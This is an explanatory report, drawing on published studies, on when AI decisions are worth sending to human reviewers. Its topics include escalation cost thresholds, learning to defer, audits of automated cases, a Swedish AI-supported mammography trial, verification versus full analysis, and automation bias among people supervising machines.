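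The models' confidence also often didn't match their accuracy. The researchers inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated without the note, and found that confidence was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's average inferred confidence, 80%, was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its confidence was as much as 38 points too low on some loan cases and 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments.

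Telling the models that an error carried four times the penalty of a review helped mainly when they could also reason at length before answering. Under those penalties, a model should decide a case itself only when it is at least 75% confident. The small model Qwen3.5-9B chose the option with the lower penalty in 62% of cases at first, 64% when told the penalties, and 79% when it also reasoned. GPT-5-mini went from 65% to 87% with both changes.

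Further training worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that took the accuracy from the note, calculated the expected cost of acting and compared it with the cost of escalating. The model then made almost no mistakes, even on the film task, which was not part of its training. But without the note, its calculations used a made-up accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and at the fourfold cost ratio it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. The training had taught it the arithmetic but had not improved its ability to detect its own errors. An organisation that has measured error rates for each type of case could do the same arithmetic in a line of ordinary code, outside the model.

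### Learning to defer

A single threshold also doesn't account for reviewers being more accurate on some kinds of cases than others. Suppose the bank's analysts, who are 85% accurate on band B overall, are 98% accurate on payments where they can reach the customer by phone and 72% accurate on the rest, and that each group makes up half the band. Escalating only the first group cuts the daily cost from 6,200 to 5,825 euros, because 72% is below the break-even point. Learning to defer is a family of machine-learning methods that find such differences from data.

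Learning to defer grew out of older work on classifiers that may decline to answer, which Chow analysed in 1970. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) explains that the older approach does not model what happens to a case after the classifier declines it. Madras and colleagues included the person in the calculation in 2018. Their work showed that taking account of an expert's strengths and biases can improve accuracy and fairness over simply declining, according to Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026). In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag treated the classifier and the rule for deferring as one problem and gave a sound method for training them together, according to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026).

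Training aims to minimise the classifier's errors on the cases it keeps plus the expert's errors on the cases the classifier passes on. The best possible rule is then to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right about the case. This is the bank's rule for fallible reviewers when review costs nothing. If deferring has a cost, the expert must be more likely to be right by some margin.

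A training program cannot easily minimise the number of errors directly, because that number changes in jumps as the model's settings change. Mozannar and Sontag use a smooth measure instead. They add "defer" to the model's possible answers. Training raises the correct answer's score on every case, and also raises the score for "defer" on cases the expert judged correctly. In use, the system escalates a case when "defer" has the highest score. With enough data and a flexible enough model, this method produces the same rule as minimising the errors directly.

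The method needs a record of how the experts perform. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) note in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* that standard training with several experts requires every expert's answer on every training case. For a bank with five analysts and 10,000 training payments, that would be 50,000 reviews, which would cost 250,000 euros at 5 euros each. Their method queries at most one expert per case, and in their tests it matched the standard method's accuracy with fewer than 40% of the queries.

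Most versions also assume that an expert's accuracy stays the same. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their system tracks whether the expert's recent decisions were right and defers less when performance drops. It beat standard learning to defer on three tasks, though with simulated experts. A real department would often learn too late whether the morning's decisions were right.

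A harder assumption to drop is that reviewers do equally well whatever the system tells them and whichever other cases it keeps for itself.

### Five designs for checking facts

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) models people's accuracy as depending on what the AI tells them. The AI gives a calibrated probability x that a statement is true, and V(x) is the probability that a person who has seen x classifies the statement correctly. On its own, the AI would pick the more likely answer and be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If x is 0.8, a person should decide only if V(0.8) is above 0.8. This is again the rule for fallible reviewers, with V(x) as the reviewer's accuracy and the cost of review set to zero.

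The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they receive, not on its wording or how the designer arrived at it. Under this assumption, one experiment that shows people all the AI's estimates is enough to predict how any other arrangement will perform. For instance, if a designer tells people only that the statements in a group are 57% likely to be true on average, V(0.57) predicts their accuracy on that group.

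How much to tell people depends on the shape of V. If V is convex, like a bowl, people do at least as well with separate estimates of 40% and 60% for two equal groups as with a single estimate of 50% for both, so showing the exact estimate is always best. V could bend the other way if precise estimates made people put in much less effort, and withholding some information would then be better.

In July 2024, 1,501 American participants each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. They could search the web and saw an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and giving accurate probabilities improved their chance of winning another 20 dollars.

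The participants were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3%. They did much better than the AI when it was unsure, reaching 62% on statements it rated 50% likely to be true. When its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than they would have by following it. The curve of their accuracy against the AI's estimate was also close to convex. On these results, the best design lets the AI decide the confident cases and gives people the rest along with its estimates.

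In September 2024 the researchers tested that design and four others on 2,000 new participants, who judged eight statements under each.

| Who decides, and what people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.8% | 74.7% |
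| People decide everything and see the exact estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough estimates | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without an estimate for the statement | 67.3% | 68.9% |

All the predictions were within 1.6 points. The largest error was in the last row, probably because the statements the AI was confident about were also easier for people, and the simple version of the method does not account for this.

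Automating the cases where the AI was confident raised accuracy by 2.6 points compared with letting people decide every case with the AI's estimate. Automation did better because participants did not move far enough towards the AI's estimate, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have added 1.7 points, and giving the AI's estimate its proper weight only 0.1. The participants were amateurs, and an earlier experiment by Agarwal and others found a different pattern among radiologists.

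Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimates for the rest added 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Those estimates were all fairly close to 50%, so they carried little information. When people decided every case, the estimates added 3.5 points, because many were close to 0% or 100%. Withholding the estimates in the automated design also reduced participants' average time per statement, counting the automated ones, from 20 seconds to about 16, partly because the AI decided slightly more cases in that version. Participants took 45 seconds per statement when they decided everything with the AI's help.

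Agarwal and colleagues aimed only for accuracy, and including the cost of each review would change their result. Their best design sent about 45% of the statements to people and was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than full automation, an average gain of roughly 3.5 points for each statement a person judged. At the bank's costs, a review has to add five points to be worthwhile, so most of these reviews would not have covered their cost. Only the most uncertain statements, where people were up to 12 points more accurate than the AI, would have been worth sending to them.

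The researchers then estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web search, it correctly classified 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements. The best design would still give people 13.9% of the statements, but would be only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than full automation, because people would barely outperform the model on most of those cases. If people saw the model's estimates and decided every case, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

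These figures combine the new model's estimates with the behaviour of the 2024 participants, who might have trusted a better model more. Mistakes in the database also make the comparison less reliable. When the researchers checked 20 of the model's apparent errors, 12 involved a wrong or ambiguous label. Any organisation can still repeat the calculation when it changes models, if it has the new model's estimates on a sample of cases and a reasonably current record of how its reviewers respond.

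### When reviews pile up

A review costs five euros when an analyst is free, but on a busy day each escalated payment also delays everything behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) works out the best rule for a language model that can pass questions to a limited pool of experts. It adds a penalty at each step for every case waiting in the queue.

The threshold has the same form, but the marginal cost of escalation replaces the review cost R. This marginal cost is the cost of the review plus the cost of the extra waiting it causes, so the threshold depends on the backlog. At the bank, sending a band B payment to an analyst who is 85% accurate saves 15 euros in expected errors. With no queue, the review costs 5 euros, so the bank gains 10. Once the backlog pushes the marginal cost above 15 euros, the bank is better off accepting the AI's verdict. Payments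 on which an error would cost more can still be worth sending to an analyst, so a bank short of reviewers should rank cases by the expected saving from a review, not by the AI's uncertainty alone.

In tests with medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when the experts could keep up, but it gave much better results when they could not. In the model, experts are always right. If real experts become less accurate when they hurry, congestion does more harm than the model predicts.

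When the queue is full, the model's answer goes out unreviewed. A bank could hold the payment instead, but it should decide this in advance, because the queue will fill up on the days with the most doubtful payments.

### Auditing the cases nobody reviewed

The threshold relies on error rates that may go out of date. If the bank learns the truth only about payments that analysts review, it will have plenty of data on band B but little evidence about whether the verdicts in band A are still 99% correct. Fraud among approved payments may surface weeks later, when customers complain, and the bank may never find out whether the payments it blocked were fraudulent.

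Saketos and colleagues describe how a few lucky early results can make a type of case look safe, so the system stops escalating it and never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Their method uses a deliberately low estimate of the AI's accuracy until enough reviews have come back, so it escalates more cases at the beginning.

Another remedy is to send a random sample of the automated cases to reviewers. It has to be random because the cases that customers contest are a poor guide to the rest, as the platforms' appeal figures showed. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that even random audits cannot guarantee today's error rate without an assumption about how fast it can change. Every automated decision made today could be right at one bank and wrong at another even if their records were identical up to this morning, so no calculation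 from those records could tell the two banks apart.

Deng's framework lets a system act in a given range of fraud scores only if recent audits support it. It takes a cautious upper estimate of the error rate from the audits, adds an allowance for their age, and compares the sum with a limit the organisation has set. Analysts decide everything else. In simulations that used three sets of financial-crime data and assumed no change over time, the system could automate 84%, 67% and 81% of cases. The total review workload still came to 24%, 46% and 43% of cases because analysts also had to do the audits, which made up more than half the workload in the third set. But with too few audits, it took longer before the system could act at all.

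The hypothetical bank could audit 2% of its 750 daily automated payments, which would cost 75 euros a day for 15 reviews. Over 30 days it would check 360 payments from band A. It should find three or four errors if the verdicts are still 99% correct and about 18 if accuracy has dropped to 95%, so it would notice a decline of that size.

Band C is harder to monitor because a month yields only 90 audits. The bank would expect three or four errors at 96% accuracy and five or six at 94%. That difference is too small to tell the two apart, even though the threshold lies between them. But a mistake would cost the bank little, since at 94% perfect review of band C would save only one euro per payment, or 150 euros a day. Random audits are good at finding the large changes that matter most, provided the auditors can recognise an error.

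### Confident errors

Of the bank's 87 daily errors, 12 fall in bands A and C, where the system's confidence is too high to trigger escalation. Preventing the 1,200 euros of losses from these errors would take 750 reviews costing 3,750 euros, so it is cheaper to leave them alone. This holds only if the errors are scattered. If a fraudster discovers a type of payment that the system approves with high confidence, they can repeat it until someone notices by means other than the routing rule.

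*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* gives figures for confident errors in medicine. The researchers calculated which cancers the AI would have missed if it had cleared the lowest-scoring examinations. They counted cancers that radiologists found at screening separately from interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next is due.

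| Share of examinations the AI clears | Cancers found at screening that it would clear | Interval cancers that it would clear |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 18.9% |
| 70% | 1.8% | 34.5% |
| 90% | 7.1% | 61.6% |

The AI gave low scores to few of the cancers that radiologists had found, but to many that they had not. No reader could have found some of the interval cancers, because they were not yet visible at screening. The AI and the radiologists tended to miss the same cases among the rest, so sending those images to a radiologist might not have helped.

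A better model does not necessarily close this gap. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of another system, which scores examinations from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. Radiologists auditing the cases would probably miss many of the same cancers, so a screening programme also has to track what happens to patients later.

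### Mammography screening in Sweden

A large Swedish trial used the older of those two versions to decide how many radiologists would read each mammography examination. In standard screening there, two radiologists read every examination. In the AI group, two radiologists still read examinations with a score of 10, and one read those with scores from 1 to 9. The radiologists saw the score, and for scores of 8 and above the software also marked suspicious areas. Escalation in this design means adding a second reader, since at least one radiologist reads every examination. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report how cancers were distributed among the scores in an interim analysis, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

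| AI score | Examinations | Radiologists | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

At that stage, radiologists had done 44% fewer readings for the AI group than for a control group of about the same size, and had found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the control group.

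Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the full results for nearly 106,000 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. Specificity was 98.5% in both, so the additional detections did not come with more false alarms.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, with 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the uncertainty ranges from 35% lower to 18% higher. The new design therefore stayed within the limit of at most 20% more interval cancers, but it is unclear whether the design prevents any.

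The trial tested routing together with the scores and marks the radiologists saw, so it cannot separate their effects. All the reading took place at one Swedish hospital, and experienced radiologists using one brand of equipment did most of it. Less experienced radiologists might do worse as the only reader of an examination that the AI has scored as low-risk.

The next step could be to let the AI clear the lowest scores by itself. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 examinations an hour. At that rate, radiologists spend around 100 hours reading for each cancer they find among scores 1 to 7. By the threshold rule, that reading is worthwhile if avoiding a missed cancer is worth more than 100 hours of a radiologist's time. The radiologists knew that these scores were low, so they may have missed cancers that a reader without the score would have found.

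Gommers told ecancer that the results do not support replacing radiologists, because at least one still read every examination. The readers also had information that the software lacked. Radiologists called back 440 women with scores from 1 to 9 for further tests, 114 of them because of symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. A programme that stopped reading low-score examinations would need another way to act on those reports.

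## How checking an AI's answer differs from working out one's own

How long a review takes and how accurate it is both depend on what the reviewer does. In an analysis, the reviewer reaches their own judgment from the case material, while in a verification they judge whether the AI's answer is right. Verification is usually quicker, but it tends to miss certain errors, and some answers take as long to check properly as to work out.

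### One payment judged both ways

Suppose a customer pays a roofing firm 4,800 euros and the bank's system escalates the payment. The system's verdict is "legitimate", with a probability of 70%, and it lists three reasons: the customer used their usual phone, entered the right password and had paid the same firm in April.

A full analysis takes the analyst 12 minutes and begins with the records. The analyst opens the customer's past payments, the payee's details and the log of recent calls, and notices that the roofing firm's account number has changed since April. There are three possible explanations: the customer is paying an ordinary bill, a thief has the phone, or a fraudster has sent a false invoice in the firm's name. The phone and the password make a thief unlikely, but they are no evidence against a false invoice, because a deceived customer would order the payment personally. The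 new account number fits a false invoice, although firms do change banks. The analyst phones the customer, who says the new number came by email. The analyst then calls the roofer, learns that the firm never changed banks, classifies the payment as fraud and writes down why.

An analyst who verifies an AI's verdict starts with the verdict and its reasons, then chooses what to check. The phone is the usual one and the records show a payment to the same firm in April, so the analyst accepts the verdict after four minutes, and the money goes to the fraudster.

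Everything this analyst checked was true. But the system's answer left out the new account number, and someone checking a list of reasons has little cause to look for a fact that isn't on it. The answer also didn't mention that the invoice might be false. The only alternative the analyst had in mind was a stolen phone, so each reason they confirmed made the verdict look stronger. Both problems arose because the system had in effect assessed whether the customer ordered the payment, when the bank needed to know whether the money would reach the person the customer meant to pay.

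The bank could fix the omission by showing changed account numbers on the screen. A wrong framing is harder to fix that way, because everything on the screen may be relevant to the question the system was built to answer.

An analyst who starts without the system's answer can also make mistakes, such as overlooking a fact the system would have listed or settling on the first explanation that comes to mind.

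*Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) connects the weakness of verification to a problem that researchers in aviation and industrial control have studied for decades. People who do a task by hand come to understand what is in front of them, what it means and what will probably happen next. People who watch a machine do it process less of the material, so they understand the situation less well when they look for the machine's mistakes. In one study the paper reviews, programmers debugging AI-written code could not use their intuition about where the fault might be, and some abandoned the code. In another, law exam answers written with AI help were more likely to miss hidden issues.

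The review looks at why generative AI sometimes makes people less productive, so it collects cases that went badly and can't show how common they are. The tools it covers date from 2024 or earlier. Newer tools make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't give the person checking their answers a fuller picture of the case.

### When an answer is easy to check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an AI's explanation helps the person and the AI do better together than either would alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In their main example, finding out whether a maze has a way through can take a long search, but if the AI draws a route, anyone can trace it with a finger and see whether it crosses a wall. The person accepts the route if it works and searches only if it doesn't.

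Even a poor adviser is useful under these conditions. In another of their examples, an AI picks the right one of 1,000 categories only 10% of the time, and a person working alone is right 80% of the time. If the person can always tell whether the AI is right, and works out the answer alone when it is wrong, their accuracy is 10% + 90% × 80%, or 82%.

Fok and Weld compare their argument with 29 results from published experiments. In all five where the explanation made verification possible, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three it was also true when people saw just the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the experiments themselves when the results were already known. The five successes also came from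 mazes, trivia and other question-answering tasks, which are very different from deciding whether someone gets a benefit.

Suppose an AI tool in a benefits office reports that an applicant earned 1,840 euros in March and links to the pay slip. An official can confirm the figure against the pay slip in seconds, as Fok and Weld would predict, but the pay slip can't show whether the applicant has a second employer. Checking a sum has the same limitation. An investigator in Michigan who added up the computer's averaged weekly wages would have got the right total but would not have learned when the claimant had worked.

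Software tests are another quick check, since a programmer only has to run them. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a reviewer with a short, tidy change that has passed all its tests. The reviewer may still not know whether the tests exercised the behaviour that matters, or which of the agent's decisions carried the most risk. An independent test can expose many failures. In one set of 1,750 runs on 50 tasks, a model submitted work every time but solved only 44% of its tasks according to an external check. In all these examples, the reviewer can quickly confirm a particular claim but still has to consider whether it is enough to decide the case.

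Holistic judgments are much harder to verify. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that classifies a film review as positive and highlights the sentences praising the special effects and the theme. Those sentences are positive, but further down the reviewer complains about the characters and calls the film terrible. A person has to read the whole review to discover this, and by then they have classified it themselves. The same goes for a tool that rates a job applicant as a strong candidate and quotes the best lines of the application.

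Claims that nothing is wrong also take a lot of work to check. To confirm that a maze has no way out, a person has to try every route. Likewise, an analyst can confirm a fraud verdict with one look-up if the payee is on the bank's list of known fraudsters, but no single look-up can confirm that a payment is legitimate. This is a problem for the bank because every payment it sends to its analysts (band B) comes with a verdict of "legitimate".

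An AI's recommendation is also hard to check without seeing the alternatives. If a maze has three exits and the AI recommends the nearest, a drawing of the route to that exit does little to show that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld expect people to benefit only if the AI draws the shortest route to each exit, though they did not test this. A buyer checking an AI's choice of supplier would similarly need to see the offers it rejected.

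Some answers can't be verified when the decision is due. An official can check the facts behind a prediction that a suspect will reoffend, but the outcome also depends on things nobody can yet know.

### What workers report

Most evidence about how widely people now check AI output is self-reported. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They described 936 tasks and rated whether six mental activities, from recalling facts to evaluating the result, took more or less effort with AI.

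Respondents usually reported less effort when using AI, but this was least common for evaluation. They said evaluation took less effort in 55% of the tasks where they rated it, compared with 69% to 79% for the other activities. They said it took more effort in 16%, compared with about 4% to 5% for the others. In their written answers, they described spending less time gathering information and solving problems, and more time verifying information and fitting the AI's solution to their needs. The researchers describe a wider move from carrying out tasks to "stewardship", in which people direct the AI and remain responsible for the result.

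Respondents checked AI output much as Fok and Weld's argument would suggest. Among them, 125 described judging it against clear criteria, such as whether code ran, and 114 compared it with outside sources. Only 23 mentioned opening the sources the AI had cited. Another 58 described obstacles to checking, such as not knowing the subject well enough. People may therefore find verification hardest on the topics where they most want help.

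Respondents said they had thought critically in 59% of the tasks. The odds that they said so fell by about half with each extra point of confidence in the AI on a five-point scale. The survey can't establish that confidence caused the difference. It also can't show how well anyone checked, because the researchers did not observe the work. Some respondents seem to have confused a task taking less effort with critical thinking taking less effort. More than 70% of the sample was under 35.

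### What translators' work logs show

Translation provides much better measurements, because agencies have had people correct machine drafts on a large scale for years. This work, called post-editing, is close to verification, although translators also rewrite the parts they reject.

In *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, Terribile (2023) analysed one translation agency's records from January 2019 to mid-June 2021, covering 90 million words and 879 linguists. Post-editors worked through 66% more words an hour than people translating without a machine draft, so the same text took about 40% less time. The difference in speed varied widely by language pair. Post-editing was 130% faster from French to English and 7% slower from English to Swedish. From English to Polish it was 18% faster on average, but slightly slower when a few extremely fast jobs were excluded.

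These are logs of real work, so they avoid the problems of self-report. However, the software stopped counting after two minutes without activity, which leaves out longer searches for a term or a fact, when some of the most careful checking may happen. The agency also chose which texts to post-edit, and it may have chosen easier ones.

Terribile also compared speed with the number of characters that translators changed, and found no strong correlation. A translator can spend a long time checking a machine-translated sentence and then leave it unchanged. The same is likely true of people who review AI decisions, so a low override rate (the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer changes the AI's verdict) doesn't show that they did little work.

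A second linguist revised every translation at the agency. Revisers worked 38% faster on post-edited texts than on ordinary translations, although the agency's quality standards and pay were the same for both. The difference in speed alone doesn't show why. The post-edited texts may have been better, or, as Terribile suggests, some revisers may have regarded post-editing as an inferior service and taken less care.

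In *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Läubli, Amrhein and colleagues also measured quality, studying four translators at a Swiss bank. Each translated two German texts with machine drafts and two without, and could use the bank's store of earlier translations for all four. Experts then marked the translations out of six without knowing which method the translators had used.

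| Translation from German | Words an hour without machine drafts | Words an hour with them | Overall quality without | Overall quality with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into French | 585 | 934 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| Into Italian | 453 | 495 | 4.75 | 4.88 |

On these figures, checking machine drafts was worthwhile, at least for French. One of the two Italian translators was 8% slower with machine drafts, and that person's translations were also among the best. The experts marked translations made from machine drafts slightly lower for cohesion (how well the sentences fit together), by a quarter of a point in both languages. This may be because people who correct a draft sentence by sentence pay less attention to the whole, but four translators are too few to be confident of that.

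Translators can also check the draft against the complete source text, an advantage many reviewers lack. If the machine drops a "not", the translator can see it in the original. The bank's analyst has no comparable text that contains everything relevant to a payment.

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) found that translators' own accounts of checking can differ from their measured performance. In the main experiment, 24 professionals corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch, some with highlights on words that were likely to be wrong. The researchers had planted 13 serious errors, for example by negating a statement or changing a number. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these errors than translators without them. Yet most said afterwards that the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would have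 missed.

The size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had only three translators per language. Translators into Italian changed more than twice as much text when they saw highlights, while those into Dutch changed about a third less and concentrated on the marked words. Marking text can therefore make reviewers check more or shift their checking to the marked parts. What people did also differed from what they reported, which is a reason for caution about surveys such as Lee and colleagues'.

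### Code review

Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, trace the practice of programmers checking each other's code back to formal inspections at IBM in the 1970s, where small teams went through code with checklists. Michael Fagan, who introduced the method, reported that inspections could find most errors before testing, in some cases up to 80%. Checking other people's work can evidently be very effective if an organisation gives it enough time and structure.

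AI has made code easier to write without making it equally easy to review. According to research that Kamalı and colleagues cite, assistants speed up individual coding tasks by more than 50%, but AI-generated changes need more rounds of review than human-written ones. Reviewers struggle most to understand why someone made a change. That is probably harder when an agent made most of the decisions and the person submitting the code has only skimmed them.

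AI can also help with the review, but in one study that Kamalı and colleagues cite, reviewers with such help reported a larger number of minor problems and no increase in serious ones. A list of small faults may draw attention away from the design, much as the list of reasons drew the bank's analyst away from the account number. Kamalı and colleagues propose that reviewers supervise several specialised agents, with people making the final decisions at key points, but they have not measured whether this would catch more serious defects.

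Simkute and colleagues report an older experiment in which programmers using GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, failed to finish their tasks more often than programmers with ordinary autocomplete, and were no faster when they did finish. The experimenters thought that judging whether the generated code was correct had become the bottleneck. Today's agents can often finish far larger tasks, so the result is weak evidence about their overall value, but larger tasks also leave more to check.

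It is unclear how much jobs have changed as a result. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, conclude that experiments show human work moving towards verification and oversight, but that labour-market data barely show this shift so far. They also object to a popular claim that AI completes professional tasks about a hundred times faster and more cheaply than people, because it covers only running the model and leaves out checking the work and putting it to use.

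### When verification is worth the lower accuracy

The bank can include that cost. Suppose an analysis takes 12 minutes and costs 15 euros, and a verification takes 4 minutes and costs 5, the price of a review in the earlier calculations. An error still costs 100 euros. If a is the analysts' accuracy when they do an analysis and v is their accuracy when they verify, the expected cost of a case is

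analysis: 15 + (1 − a) × 100

verification: 5 + (1 − v) × 100.

Verification saves 10 euros of staff time, so it is cheaper overall as long as it lowers accuracy by less than ten percentage points (a − v < 0.10).

Band B contains cases on both sides of that line. In the earlier example, analysts were 98% accurate on payments where they could reach the customer by phone and 72% accurate on the rest. Suppose those figures came from verification, and that a full analysis would raise them to 99% and 88%.

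| What the bank does | Accuracy, customer reachable | Cost per payment | Accuracy, customer not reachable | Cost per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the AI's verdict | 70% | 30 euros | 70% | 30 euros |
| Verifies | 98% | 7 euros | 72% | 33 euros |
| Analyses | 99% | 16 euros | 88% | 27 euros |

If the customer answers the phone, one question resolves most cases, so a longer analysis adds only one point of accuracy and more than doubles the cost. The roofing payment would be an exception, because the customer did order it. If nobody answers, the analyst has to use the records to rule out fraud. A full analysis is then 16 points more accurate than verification and is the cheapest of the three options.

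Under the earlier assumptions, the bank did best by leaving these unreachable customers' payments to the AI. Under the new ones, analysing all 125 of them each day would save another 375 euros, but it would require 25 extra hours of analysts' time, which is more than three full shifts.

The margin depends heavily on the cost of an error. At 1,000 euros per error, it shrinks from ten points to one, and the bank would be indifferent between verifying and analysing, even for payments whose customers it can reach. At 20 euros, it grows to 50 points, and almost any verification would be good enough.

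Verification can also cost more than it first appears to, because a reviewer who rejects the AI's answer may still have to work out the right one. An analyst who rejects a verdict of "legitimate" has in effect answered "fraud", but an official who rejects an AI's calculation of a benefit still has to calculate it correctly, and a lawyer who rejects its draft of a contract still has to produce the right one. If one verification in five ends in a rejection followed by a full analysis, the average cost rises from 5 euros to 8, and the margin falls from ten points to seven.

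An organisation can find out which method suits its own cases by randomly assigning some of them to each and comparing the decisions with what later turns out to be true. About 140 cases for each method would usually be enough to detect a difference between 85% and 95% accuracy. The organisation should compare the methods separately for cases that are easy to check and cases that are hard to check, because an average over all of band B would have hidden the difference between the two groups of customers. Staff who switch permanently to verification may also lose some of their skill at analysis, which a short trial would not reveal.

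## Why reviewers stop checking

The bank's cost for a verification is based on the analyst spending four minutes on the payment. People who supervise a machine often spend less time checking than expected, and psychologists were studying why long before banks used AI. Their experiments suggest several causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Steady reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants had to catch those themselves.

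The routine's detection rate stayed high or stayed low throughout for some participants, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with a steady routine were much worse at catching its failures than people with a changing one. Some of the steady routines had low detection rates, so high accuracy can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps people decide how much attention a machine needs and stop revising that judgment when the machine's performance never changes.

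The effect disappeared when participants had nothing to do except monitor, and they caught failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability varied. An analyst who checks AI verdicts between phone calls is therefore at more risk of missing errors than one who does nothing else. The testers who refused fewer dangerous commands as their Claude Code sessions went on also had coding work competing for their attention. However, *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in single tasks too, such as looking for cancer on medical images.

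### Errors of omission and commission

People make an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. They make an error of commission when they follow a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, two psychologists who worked with NASA, studied both.

In a 1992 simulator experiment by Mosier and others, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe, an automated checklist advised pilots facing an engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake. In a 1998 study of pilots flying with computerised displays, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues attributed such errors to pilots using automated cues as a shortcut instead of searching carefully for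 information. The more experienced pilots in that study were more prone to errors of omission.

The pilot studies don't show how many of the missed events people would have missed without an aid. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick addressed this in an experiment published in 1999, which Skitka describes in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each did a simplified flight task with 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges and map were always right.

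| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students without the aid noticed nearly all of the six unannounced events, so those events were not hard to see. Only one student with the aid followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six. Students with the aid still did better overall, because it helped them with the other 88 events. An organisation that measured only the errors would conclude that it should remove an aid that was improving the work.

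Students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (correlation 0.66). Exaggerated faith in the aid does not explain the result well, because students thought on average that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They answered these questions after the task, so some may have been explaining their own behaviour in hindsight.

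### Rare errors

Someone reviewing a good AI system spends most of the time looking for errors that are not there. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues tested how rare targets affect visual search. When the share of searches containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

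The usual explanation is that people give up sooner when targets are rare. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes how searchers inspect less of the display before answering that nothing is there, so they answer faster and miss more. Some of these misses are hasty responses, and people in one laboratory study caught their mistakes when they could correct their last answer. But trained radiologists and airport screeners show this low-prevalence effect too, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls it stubborn because many attempts to reduce it have failed.

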